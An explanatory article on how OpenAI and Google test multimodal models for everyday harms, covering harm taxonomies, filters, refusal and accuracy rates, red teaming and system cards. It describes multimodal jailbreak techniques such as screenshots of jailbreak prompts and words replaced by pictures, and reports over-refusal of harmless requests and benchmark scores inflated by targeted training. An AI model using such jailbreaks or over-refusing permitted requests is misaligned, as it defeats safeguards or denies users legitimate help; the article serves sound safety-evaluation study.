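# How developers assess everyday harms before releasing multimodal AI models

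## Everyday harms and the decision to release a multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images, audio and video. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about a photograph and a program that turns a written description into a picture. Before releasing such a model, its developer lists the harms it might cause, tests for them, adds protections and decides whether to launch. Most of the harms on the list are everyday ones, such as a fake nude of a real person, a racist joke, bad advice about a rash, or a user growing too attached to a friendly voice. Informed people disagree about what the tests for these harms show and whether that is enough to justify a release.

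An everyday harm is harm to people or groups from ordinary use or common misuse of a model, such as a fake nude. A severe risk is a risk of catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually test for the two separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026 for the company's image generator, describes one set of tests for sexual, hateful and violent pictures and another for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

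Everyday harms are also called "mundane harms" because they are ordinary, though they can be serious for the victim. A medical scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the picture is the left side of the body. Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, was inconsistent in reading such pictures, and OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) warns that confusing left and right is very dangerous. Misreading a scan is an ordinary mistake, but someone who acted on it might treat the wrong lung. Models read images far better in 2026 than they did then, but confusing left and right on a scan is still just as dangerous.

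### The model, the system and the product

The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus the filters around it, which can stop a request before it reaches the model or a result before it reaches the user. The product is the app people use, with its purpose, audience, instructions and warnings. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind review of more than 200 safety tests, uses "AI system" more broadly, for everything from a bare model to a finished application. But a test result means little unless the reader knows whether the testers examined the model, the system or the product.

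OpenAI's figures for Images 2.5 show why. The company ran its safety test on prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Of the prompts aimed at sexual content, 10.4% ended in a safe picture from the main model in the release. The filters blocked 89.1%. In the remaining 0.52% of cases a forbidden picture would have reached the user. Anyone who counted only the safe pictures would fail the model, while anyone who looked at what users would see might well pass the system. The previous version, Images 2.0, produced exactly the same share of safe pictures but let through 2.07% of forbidden ones, so whatever improvement there was came from better blocking. (The difference was not statistically significant.)

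The 89.1% does not exactly measure how the model would behave alone, because some of the blocking happens before it draws anything, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for that. Still, the filters blocked only 11.9% of the prompts for hateful content, while 87.7% ended in a safe picture, leaving 0.36%. The final rates for sexual and hateful content are close, but the protection against sexual pictures depends far more on the filters. That would matter a great deal if a developer published the model for anyone to download, because users could then run it without the filters.

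The harm an error can do also depends on the product the model is built into. In 2023 Be My Eyes built GPT-4V into Be My AI, a tool that describes photographs to blind people. By September of that year 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. One of them complained that the tool had confidently listed a dish that was not on the menu. That is a nuisance, but the same mistake on a list of ingredients could kill someone with an allergy. Be My Eyes therefore warned users not to rely on the tool for allergens, prescriptions or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer.

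Faces raised a different problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse most questions about the age or race of people in pictures, partly to protect privacy and avoid bias. Blind testers pleaded for the information about faces that sighted people get by looking. OpenAI began designing an exception for Be My Eyes that would let the model describe people without naming them. Answers that OpenAI counted as failures in a general chatbot were therefore close to the main purpose of this product.

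### How a harm gets from a list to a published result

Developers use a harm taxonomy, an organised list of kinds of harm, to decide what to test. The one that Rauh and colleagues use has six broad areas, ranging from hateful content to environmental damage. A developer's safety policy sets out what its model may not produce, and reviewers judge outputs against it. In an evaluation, testers pick a harm, decide what observable thing will count as an instance of it, and measure how often it occurs. Red teaming is less structured. Testers try to make the model misbehave, and often find problems that nobody had thought to measure. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm. The developer can train it into the model or add it around the model, as with filters and account bans. At release, the developer reports the tests, limits and safeguards in a system card. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment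 safety* page, which collects the company's system cards, had recent ones for image, voice and cybersecurity models.

Red teamers found that early versions of GPT-4V readily made ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the image or sound does not support, such as their job or character. When a tester showed the model a picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, it focused on her body weight. OpenAI decided that the model should refuse questions of this kind about people and trained it on examples from the red teaming that people had reviewed. In OpenAI's tests afterwards, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences.

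Developers still work in roughly this order. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. Red teamers began testing the models before they had any safety training, and OpenAI used the early findings to decide which harms to work on first. These included sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the model. Two later rounds of red teaming checked the fixes. The testers used the models without filters, whereas the released system checks the conversation as it happens and can interrupt a reply or end the call.

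The easiest way to reach a 100% refusal rate is to over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests as well as harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), for an earlier model that could talk, gives an example. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still name the author of a famous quotation read aloud. At launch, the model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused but answered only 83% of those it should have answered. The main results for Images 2.5, two years later, include no comparable figure for harmless requests, because every prompt in that test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture.

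### Why images and sound change the problem

Harmless text and a harmless image can combine into something harmful, so developers can't simply extend their earlier text filters to multimodal models by checking the words and the picture separately. Rauh and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is a remark about skunks when it appears beside a picture of one but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people.

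The skunk example comes from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). Working at Facebook, they assembled 10,000 memes to test whether software could detect hatred conveyed by a picture and text in combination. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a replacement picture or text that would make it harmless, so that a program using only the picture or only the text would do badly. The best program they tried classified 69.5% of the memes correctly, compared with 84.7% for trained people and 50% for guessing.

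By 2026 the best models did much better at this kind of task. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,630 captioned pictures in which any harm comes from the combination of picture and caption. They scored models on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the harmful and the harmless items. Guessing scores about 50 on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81, but six smaller models that anyone can download scored between 46 and 67, and three of those did worse than guessing.

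In a sample of their explanations, the downloadable models described the image and the text adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but explained why the pair was harmful in only 52% to 76%. For example, one picture showed a machine with hundred-dollar bills coming out of it and the words "look like a million bucks", a joke about counterfeiting. A model described the machine and the money and explained the idiom, but judged the pair benign. When Saha and colleagues told the downloadable models to describe each part first and then consider how the two interact, scores rose by 17.5 points on average, so the models had some of the ability but did not use it unprompted. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so the score of 81 isn't necessarily the limit of what models can do.

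This weakness matters all the more because developers also use multimodal models as filters. OpenAI's filter for Images 2.5 is itself a model that examines prompts and pictures, and the company analyses the two together to catch malicious edits. Video is even harder to check. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI ran frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene through various safety models, and used a monitor that could block the finished video. Checking each part separately can miss what the parts mean in combination. Rauh and colleagues give the example of genuine footage of a routine military exercise, which becomes disinformation when paired with an invented soundtrack about an invasion.

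People can also use images to get words past a text filter. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI turned text prompts known to defeat a model's safety training into screenshots. It also replaced words with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". With extra training and a refusal system outside the model, OpenAI met its target of refusing every prompt in a set of screenshots. It also added software that read any text in an image and passed it to the existing text filter. The filter for Images 2.5 can check the image directly.

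A picture may do more harm than a sentence with the same content. Rauh and colleagues cite research from the 1970s showing that people remember images better than text, and suggest that violent, defamatory or sexual images may therefore hurt more than the equivalent words. They also cite evidence that people find misinformation more convincing in audiovisual form. None of this evidence measures the additional harm directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a failure rate acceptable for text is acceptable for pictures.

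The easiest way to test a talking model is to transcribe its speech and apply existing text tests, as OpenAI did for most of its tests of GPT-4o. But a transcript leaves out tone, so sarcasm can be lost. It also leaves out the identity of the voice, so a faked recording of a real person saying something bland would seem harmless. During testing, GPT-4o once shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI added a separate filter to detect any voice other than the approved ones, and it caught every meaningful deviation in the company's tests. OpenAI also restricted erotic and violent speech, on the grounds that hearing it may be worse than reading it.

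By 2026 voice imitation was less of a worry, at least for OpenAI's models. Red teamers found that the GPT-Live models complied with the rules on voice cloning and impersonation before OpenAI had worked specifically on either problem. However, one of the main GPT-Live tests still used transcription. OpenAI transcribed recordings that users had agreed to share, then generated and judged the models' replies.

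### From a failure rate to a decision

The 0.52% figure for sexual pictures comes from an adversarial test set, made up of prompts chosen to provoke violations. OpenAI warns that these prompts do not reflect normal traffic, so the figure is not the share of ordinary requests that go wrong. To estimate that share, a developer needs a representative test set, with prompts drawn from or modelled on what people really ask. Even real prompts can be unrepresentative. The GPT-Live recordings came from real conversations, but OpenAI picked cases that its older voice models had handled badly.

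The rate of harm in ordinary use matters because the volume is so large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools in November. If one in a million were seriously harmful (an illustrative rate), that would be 4,000 harmful images a week.

No test can settle whether 4,000 is too many. Rauh and colleagues point out that evaluation is never neutral, because people choose which harms to measure and then compare the results with a standard such as "safe enough". OpenAI has written down such standards for severe risks, and it reports that Images 2.5 stayed below its thresholds for dangerous biological and cyber capability. But the card for that release contains no threshold for sexual, hateful or violent pictures.

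## How developers list harms and turn the list into tests

When Google assessed its first Gemini models in 2023, it drew on risks that researchers had already identified. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was one source. It sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language; leaks of private information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from talking to a machine that seems human; and effects on jobs, access to technology and the environment. The researchers collected the risks from academic research, civil society groups, news reports and their own experience, and marked each as observed or anticipated.

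They did not cover the working conditions of people who label training data, risks specific to one application, or anything that depended on capabilities several years away. They also left out models that combine language with vision, which they thought needed a separate assessment.

The list was meant to help people choose remedies. If a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, the obvious remedy is to clean the training set, though limiting who can use the model may help too. Weidinger and colleagues warned that reducing one harm can increase another. For example, measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups, and a developer who tested only for toxicity would miss this.

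Google also used the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) to inform its risk assessments before launches, according to the company's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024). Renee Shelby and colleagues built the taxonomy by reviewing computing research on algorithms in general and grouping the harms they found. Researchers had studied some harms much more than others. They agreed most about representational harms, such as stereotyping, and allocative harms, such as unfairly denying people loans. For other kinds of harm, Shelby and colleagues suspected that the literature understated the range. A list compiled from this literature inherits the imbalance, and tests based on the list may too.

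The DeepMind list also influenced work outside Google. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used a later version of the list as the starting framework for its database, partly because it was among the most cited works in the review.

### Six areas for multimodal models

By 2024 researchers had produced separate lists for text, audio and image generators. Rauh and colleagues combined these into one taxonomy for multimodal models, again with six areas:

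- Representation and toxicity harms: a system misrepresents groups of people or produces hateful or abusive content. One image generator drew only Christian churches when people asked for "a house of worship".
- Misinformation harms: a system produces or helps spread false or misleading information. An AI-generated picture led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell.
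- Information and safety harms: a system leaks, infers or generates private or hazardous information. An image generator might reproduce private pictures from its training data.
- Malicious use: a system makes it cheaper or easier for people to do harm, for instance by producing deepfakes in bulk.
- Human autonomy and integrity harms: a system undermines people's control over their own decisions or exploits their psychological weaknesses. A chatbot might win someone's trust and then nudge them into unsafe behaviour.
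- Socioeconomic and environmental harms: a system worsens inequality or damages society, the economy or the natural environment. The example here is underpaid data labelling, which the 2021 list had excluded.

The areas overlap. The Pentagon picture is misinformation whoever made it, but it is also malicious use if its maker meant to deceive people. This overlap matters little in a list meant to keep developers from forgetting a harm, but it matters more once a developer has to put each failure in one category and report a rate for each category.

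### From assessment to policy at Google

Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how the company turned such lists into tests. A team at Google DeepMind first wrote impact assessments, which describe the benefits and harms a model might bring. The assessments covered text, image and video inputs, and the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed them.

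The council, a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts, can also ask for new research, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). Its reviews of early multimodal models showed that the company needed better ways to measure bias when a model takes in one medium and produces another. Staff then adopted some existing tests and developed others.

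Besides trying to foresee harms, Google monitored incidents involving released systems. From experience with earlier models, it expected people to ask Gemini about medicine, employment and current affairs, so it paid particular attention to those subjects.

A separate team assessed each product before launch. For Google's Gemini Advanced, a chatbot that used the largest model, the resulting protections included a reminder to double-check facts and a notice not to rely on the chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice. Neither changes what the model produces, so testing the model alone would not measure their effect.

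Google then turned its concerns into safety policies for Gemini, which covered child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons, and malicious content. Further guidelines covered bias and giving neutral, factual answers. Google used the categories in these policies to measure whether a model was ready for launch. It also tested for some risks from the impact assessment, but it was much clearer how a harm with its own policy category would affect the launch decision.

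The policies were still too general to train a model on. Google's engineers divided them into about 20 harm types, including hate speech, unfounded medical advice and suggestions to do something dangerous. They then collected requests likely to provoke each type. Policy experts and engineers based some of these on failures they had already seen. Language models wrote others from the policy and a few keywords, such as words for a particular group of people. The engineers found more through automated red teaming.

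Google paired the requests with safe and helpful answers and trained the models on them. Text-only examples did not work when a harmful request combined text with a picture, so the company had to build a separate multimodal set. This is a strong reason to test each medium directly, since a model could follow a policy when a request contains only text and break it when someone attaches a photograph.

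### The tests, and why some prompts stay secret

Google evaluated the models in four ways. It ran development evaluations throughout training, and engineers used the results to improve the models. At major milestones, a group outside the development team ran assurance evaluations to inform reviews and release decisions. Google's red teams attacked the models in less structured ways. Independent groups outside Google designed their own tests, ran them mostly with Google's filters on, and wrote their own reports. Google ran its own content-safety tests without the filters.

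The test prompts differed by medium. For text, a language model generated prompts in 12 languages from examples that people had checked. For images, Google asked experienced content moderators to find pictures and write hostile questions about them, because it thought synthetic pictures might not capture the variety of what users upload. For video, it enlisted more than 1,000 employees from 39 countries and regions.

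Translating an English test into other languages would not have been enough, because hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States. Even an accurate translation can test for an insult that nobody in Japan uses.

For assurance evaluations, Google withheld the prompts from the model's developers and gave them only general findings. The developers might learn, for example, that the model gives poor medical advice, but not see the questions that revealed this. Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the prompts. One is data contamination. If test questions get into the training data, a model can score well because it has seen them before. The other is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Even developers who never train on the test prompts may keep adjusting a model until it passes those prompts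 but still fails on similar ones.

Google saw this problem with HellaSwag, a public test of ordinary ability in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. A hundred extra training steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's training material raised the score of Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. So little training is very unlikely to have made the model much more sensible in general. A developer could inflate a safety score in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

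Still, a held-out set guards against only some errors. For text and images, Google wrote one collection of prompts and split it between development and assurance. If the people who wrote the collection overlooked a kind of harm, neither half will test for it. Outside testers and red teamers are more useful for finding such gaps because they don't have to start from the same collection.

Prompts can also become outdated. Weidinger and colleagues note that tests become less reliable as they appear in training data, and that a policy change may require new tests. They recommend testing at several stages, because early tests give developers more chance to change a model, while later tests show more accurately what harm it does.

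### Google's procedure in 2026

The process is broadly the same today, though Google has reorganised the people who carry it out. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind now approves model releases, and other reviewers handle the many applications that use the models. A team that looks for harmful content completed more than 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video. Google said in 2024 that it kept updating its internal list of risks using research, user feedback and red-teaming results.

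The cards for individual models give some idea of what a launch standard looks like. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model met launch thresholds for child safety that expert teams had developed. For Google's content policies in general, it makes the weaker claim that safety was similar to or better than that of the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison can show that safety has not declined, but it is reassuring only if the previous model was safe enough.

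Safety policies change more slowly than models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the safety policies that apply to the newer model.

### What the lists have in common

The table compares the research taxonomy with four lists that developers have used. Neither company sorts its categories into the research areas, so the matches are approximate. Google gives its 2026 areas as examples, so a gap in that column does not mean Google has no rule.

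| Research area (Rauh and colleagues, 2024) | GPT-4V test groups (OpenAI, 2023) | Gemini 1.0 policy areas (Google, 2023) | Key policy areas (Google, 2026) | Images 2.5 test categories (OpenAI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Representation, allocation and quality of service | Child sexual abuse and exploitation; hate speech; harassment; guidelines on bias | Child safety; sexual content | Sexual; hate; violence and gore; extremism; abuse |
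| Misinformation | – | Guidelines on neutral, factual answers | Medical information | Political |
| Information and safety | Privacy | Dangerous content | Dangerous content | – |
| Malicious use | Harmful content (help with illicit behaviour); cybersecurity | Malicious content | – | Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing |
| Human autonomy and integrity | – | – | – | – |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | – | – | – | – |
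| No clear match | Multimodal jailbreaks | – | – | Self-harm; other |

Some of the differences come from the products. GPT-4V read pictures and wrote text, so OpenAI tested whether it would identify a person in a photograph. Images 2.5 makes pictures, so violence and gore have their own category. Other differences come from how companies classify the same harm. OpenAI counts self-harm separately, while Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* put instructions for suicide and self-harm under dangerous activities. A multimodal jailbreak, such as a screenshot of a prompt that defeats safety training, is a method of attack that could lead to almost any of the harms.

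All this makes it hard to compare companies' failure rates. A rate for "dangerous content" that includes self-harm measures something different from one that excludes it, even if the testers are equally strict.

### What drops out between the list and the test

Two rows of the table are empty, for different reasons. Developers test for some harms to human autonomy, but under other headings. Google tested whether the first Gemini models could persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversations, and classed this work as testing for dangerous capabilities, which might enable large-scale harm. It has since added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers manipulation alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI made emotional reliance an early priority in its safety work on the GPT-Live voice models.

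This changes the standard as well as the heading. A chatbot could stay below a threshold for severe manipulation and still pester a lonely person to keep talking, so someone needs to test for everyday manipulation too.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms are missing for a more practical reason. Google says it considered the wider environmental and economic effects of multimodal models, but the tests it describes mostly cover content, bias, dangerous capabilities and security. None of them measures energy use or lost jobs, which nobody could find by reading a model's answers. Weidinger and colleagues say that Google concentrated on early signs of harm, such as what a model produces, and they suggest dividing the rest of the work among whoever is best placed to do it. That seems reasonable for effects on employment, which depend on what thousands of employers do, but less convincing for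 electricity, since a developer should be in a good position to know how much it used.

Google considered whether people might misuse Gemini for surveillance, particularly by using it to turn pictures and video into text, but it describes no test that deals with this directly. The omission is harder to explain because OpenAI had already tested for part of the risk. It measured whether GPT-4V would identify celebrities, politicians and private individuals in photographs, using pictures of employees for the private individuals. It also tested whether the model could work out where a photograph was taken, and found that it could usually narrow the location down only to the city. These tests show whether a model has abilities that a police force or a stalker would want, though not how they would use them.

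A test can also cover less than the harm it is named for. OpenAI put "allocation" in the name of one group of GPT-4V tests, which measured refusals to make ungrounded inferences and how accurately the model recognised gender, race and age in different groups of people. The tests didn't cover decisions about who gets a job or a loan. OpenAI acknowledged that even a model equally accurate for everyone could affect groups differently, depending on how people used it.

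Google limited its bias tests to question sets in which the right behaviour was clear, because a good answer in open conversation depends so much on context. Capable models soon reached close to 99% accuracy on most of these sets, but near-perfect scores on easy tests are weak evidence about the harm the tests were meant to assess. Google took the scores as a sign that more capable models may stereotype less, but also said that the field needed tests that went beyond binary gender and common stereotypes.

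### One harm from list to score

The later steps matter a lot for a harm like ungrounded inference, which had no entry under that name in the 2021 list. The list did include stereotyping and the risk that a model might correctly infer private information. Ungrounded inference is closer to stereotyping, because the model has no good basis for its guess and may rely on what it associates with people who look a certain way.

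OpenAI had decided that GPT-4V should refuse questions that invite such guesses, so its 100% score means that it refused every question in the test. The questions included "what job does she have?" and "who is more dangerous?", each paired with a picture that did not give enough information to answer. An automatic check recorded whether the model refused.

Google asked similar questions, such as what level of education a person in a photograph had. But it also included pictures with relevant evidence, such as someone doing a task that requires a qualification. Human reviewers recorded whether the model refused and, if it answered, whether it relied on something visible. Google then looked for differences by skin tone and apparent gender. It published its conclusion in words: the models could make ungrounded inferences when prompted, but did not consistently make more of them about one group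 than another.

The two tests reward different behaviour. If a user uploaded a picture of a surgeon at work and asked about her education, a model that refused every such question would score perfectly on OpenAI's measure, but Google's reviewers could see that it had ignored good evidence. A model that made groundless guesses about everybody might still show no difference between groups in Google's analysis. OpenAI called its blanket refusal conservative and hoped to relax it in low-risk situations. To do that safely, it would need to know when an answer is grounded, which it can't learn by counting refusals.

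### From matching categories to judging outcomes

By 2026 OpenAI says it had moved from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach", which checks outputs against a list of harms, to evaluating the real risk of harmful outputs. It reports this change in the card for Images 2.5, where it also says that it has studied how harms arise in actual use. The card gives little detail, but testers probably now ask whether the user would end up with a harmful picture, rather than whether a request or picture belongs under a heading such as violence.

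The published results fit that reading, since they count a final failure only when a forbidden picture would reach the user. A request for a gory picture that produces a harmless one is not a failure, even though the request itself clearly belongs under violence.

OpenAI had already used evidence from real use in July and August 2023, when it examined a sample of early testers' requests to GPT-4V, including requests for medical advice and attempts to identify people, and used the findings to refine its tests. Google also considers more than the number of violations. After automated tests of Gemini 3 Flash, its staff reviewed the flagged material by hand and found that the apparent declines in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Considering severity is sensible, because a mildly rude caption and a sexual picture of a child should not count equally. But it gives more influence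 to whoever decides what is egregious, and outsiders can't check those decisions from a summary.

Developers who judge outcomes still need a list of harms. OpenAI reports its results in nine categories, and software decides, sometimes wrongly, whether a picture breaks the policy. The categories also determine which failures readers can see. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as the new danger of Images 2.5 but gives no separate failure rate for them. It counts fabricated or compromising pictures of real people under "other", in the same figure as religious satire and jailbreak attempts.

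## Tests of models that read images

For models that take in images and answer in text, developers mostly measure the refusal rate, which is the share of risky requests the model declines, and accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly. OpenAI used both to test GPT-4V before its release in September 2023, and measured accuracy with five-option multiple-choice questions.

A high refusal rate is good if the requests are harmful, but whether high accuracy is good depends on the question. A model should read a prescription label correctly, but when a user asks for the name of a stranger in a photograph, the developer may want the model to score zero. For questions about age or race, the developer also wants to know whether accuracy is equal across groups. If a shop used a model to check customers' ages and the model mistook Asian adults for minors more often than other adults,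 the shop would wrongly turn them away more often.

### Faces, places and puzzles

OpenAI tested GPT-4V's ability to identify people in pictures. In a sample of early testers' prompts, 20% sought a general explanation or description, with questions such as "who is this?" In one task, the model was given a reference picture of someone and had to find the same person among other pictures. In another, it had to name a celebrity or politician from a single photograph. OpenAI got the model to refuse more than 98% of identification requests and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

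Random guessing among five options would be right about 20% of the time, so the score of zero suggests that the model was withholding answers. It could probably still recognise faces, and a user who found a way around the refusals might have got a name. The model refused more than 98% of the requests. If it answered the rest and was never right, it may have given wrong names, which can also cause harm, for example if someone is mistaken for a wanted criminal.

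OpenAI tested age, race and gender with public sets of face photographs, including FairFace, which has a balanced mix of people. It reported similar accuracy across the three traits and gave the lowest and highest results for any group. It still added the refusals that Be My Eyes testers complained about, because a model that is equally accurate for every group can still harm some groups more than others.

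Two other abilities were harder to classify as good or bad. One was working out where a photograph was taken, which helps both travellers and stalkers. The other was solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. A model that solves them can reason about pictures, but it could also let automated programs into services meant for people. OpenAI did not publish how accurate a model would have to be at either task for the result to count against a release.

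By 2026, OpenAI had published thresholds for severe risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets a warning threshold of 31% accuracy on a set of multimodal questions about solving problems in virology experiments. Reaching that threshold is one indication that a model has a high level of biological capability. GPT-6 Sol, one of the smaller models in the GPT-6 family, scored 50.6%.

### Harmful requests with pictures in them

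OpenAI took prompts from its text tests on self-harm and on erotic and violent content, and replaced up to two words in each with pictures. If the model refuses the written prompt but answers the version with pictures, the pictures probably caused the difference.

To make training examples on illicit behaviour, OpenAI had GPT-4 pick out the two most harmful short phrases in a written request, replaced each with an image from the web, and had people remove examples that had lost their meaning. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

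Prompts like these resemble picture puzzles, which few people send to chatbots. Someone who wants illicit advice is more likely to photograph a lock and ask how to open it. A model trained on picture puzzles may also have learned to refuse prompts in that format more often. If so, it would do better on the test than on the photograph of the lock.

The perfect score on screenshots of harmful prompts depended partly on a refusal system outside the model. The 97.2% for illicit advice and the 100% for ungrounded inferences measure the model's own behavior after training.

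The company also checked how often the model refused in the short, plain style it wanted, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." With training, the share of refusals in this style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. The trained model refused every request for an ungrounded inference in the test, but half of those refusals were in some other style. A refusal rate counts them all as successes, even though some may have been wordy, lectured the user, or hinted at the guess the model was supposed to withhold.

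### What red teamers found in GPT-4V

The outside experts who red-teamed GPT-4V looked for kinds of failure but did not estimate how often each kind occurred. Their most useful findings concern requests that a model has no reason to refuse.

Medically trained testers asked GPT-4V questions as a patient might and as a professional might. The model confused left and right on scans, and sometimes answered a question correctly and then got the same question wrong. OpenAI concluded that it was not fit for any medical function. A refusal test could not have led to this conclusion, because asking about a scan is legitimate. An accuracy test could have, but only if the testers had asked each question several times.

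The model made similar mistakes with scientific images. When two labels were close together in a diagram, it sometimes merged them into a term that does not exist. It missed mathematical symbols and misread colour codes. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structure, but correctly recognised some poisonous mushrooms. A forager who had seen it identify a few mushrooms correctly might well have relied on it to identify others.

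Inaccuracy sometimes made the model safer. Testers got it to explain how to make a dangerous synthetic opioid, but the instructions contained errors that limited their usefulness. This is a reason to assess refusals and accuracy together. If a later model has the same refusal rate but makes fewer mistakes, each failure to refuse will do more harm.

On hateful content, the model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group. It was less reliable with obscure names and with symbols. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising certain hate figures when a user supplied their picture without naming them. It also gave the medieval meaning of the Templar cross but did not mention that American hate groups had adopted it. OpenAI added refusals for some obvious cases and described the problem as ongoing.

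When testers showed the model the flags of two US states and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. This is unlikely to affect where people move, but it matters for testing because results from showing pictures in only one order may partly reflect that order.

OpenAI's more recent system cards test health advice with a separate benchmark, HealthBench, which scores answers in health conversations. OpenAI reports that on the version for clinicians' work, the score rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence of better medical answers in general, but it does not measure how often the newer models confuse left and right on a scan.

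### Google's tests of the first Gemini models

To test Google's first Gemini models, content moderators prepared pictures and questions that were probably closer to real use than OpenAI's picture puzzles, which kept the wording of an existing text test. People also judged Gemini's answers, and they can spot kinds of harmful answers that no automatic check was designed to find. But human judgement is slow and expensive, so a team can't repeat such a test after every small change to a model.

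Google found that its models performed worse on images from poorer regions. A refusal test would never detect this, because a user who gets a worse description of a household object has asked for nothing harmful. The gap can also be hard to see in an average score. If 90% of the test pictures come from rich countries, a model that is right about 95% of those and 75% of the rest still averages 93%.

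Yet Google had found no consistent group differences in the same models' ungrounded inferences, so a good result on one kind of fairness is little evidence that a model will do well on another.

### OpenAI's image tests in 2026

For images, OpenAI has moved from counting refusals to measuring the share of answers that contain nothing its policies forbid, a score it called "not_unsafe" until September 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four kinds of forbidden request that combine text with an image: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content.

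A model can pass this test by refusing or by giving a helpful answer that stays within the rules. If someone sends a picture of pills with a message about wanting to die, the model could refuse, or it could urge the person to call a crisis line and keep talking with them. The second answer is clearly better, but the GPT-4V test that checked for a preferred style of refusal would have marked it wrong. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5 system card that language models grade its text tests that use the same score.

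The table gives the percentage of answers that were safe. The July figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the August figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update for versions of the models that answer ordinary chats. Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest model.

| Model | Published | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content |
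|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | July | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | July | 98.8 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 99.9 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | 99.6 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | August | 99.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 99.7 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 98.4 |
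| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | August | 99.2 | 98.2 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | August | 98.6 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August version) | August | 98.4 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 99.4 |

The July scores are all close to the maximum, and OpenAI found none of the declines from earlier models statistically significant. The August scores for self-harm are much worse, all below the lowest July score for self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer to 1.1% of these requests in July and 7.7% in August. OpenAI ran the August tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where a model spends the least effort before it answers, because most people use the models that way.

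The August Sol is a different version of the model, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, graders and test sets change. Still, the pattern holds for all five August models, so models probably handle these pictures less safely when they think less. If so, the August figures better reflect what most users get.

The Instant models also show the weakness of judging a model by comparison with its predecessor, as Google largely did for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the model's image results as on par with those of GPT-5.3 Instant. That was accurate, but according to the August figures, both models answered about one in eight of the self-harm requests unsafely.

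OpenAI ran the same image tests on the GPT-6 models in September 2026 and renamed the score "safe completion". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of them, generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on hate, though that difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, except on erotic content, where they did significantly better.

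### The tests that disappeared

OpenAI used to run two more image tests, on illicit behaviour and on planning attacks, but had removed both by April 2026. It explains that its general tests of disallowed content already measure these harms.

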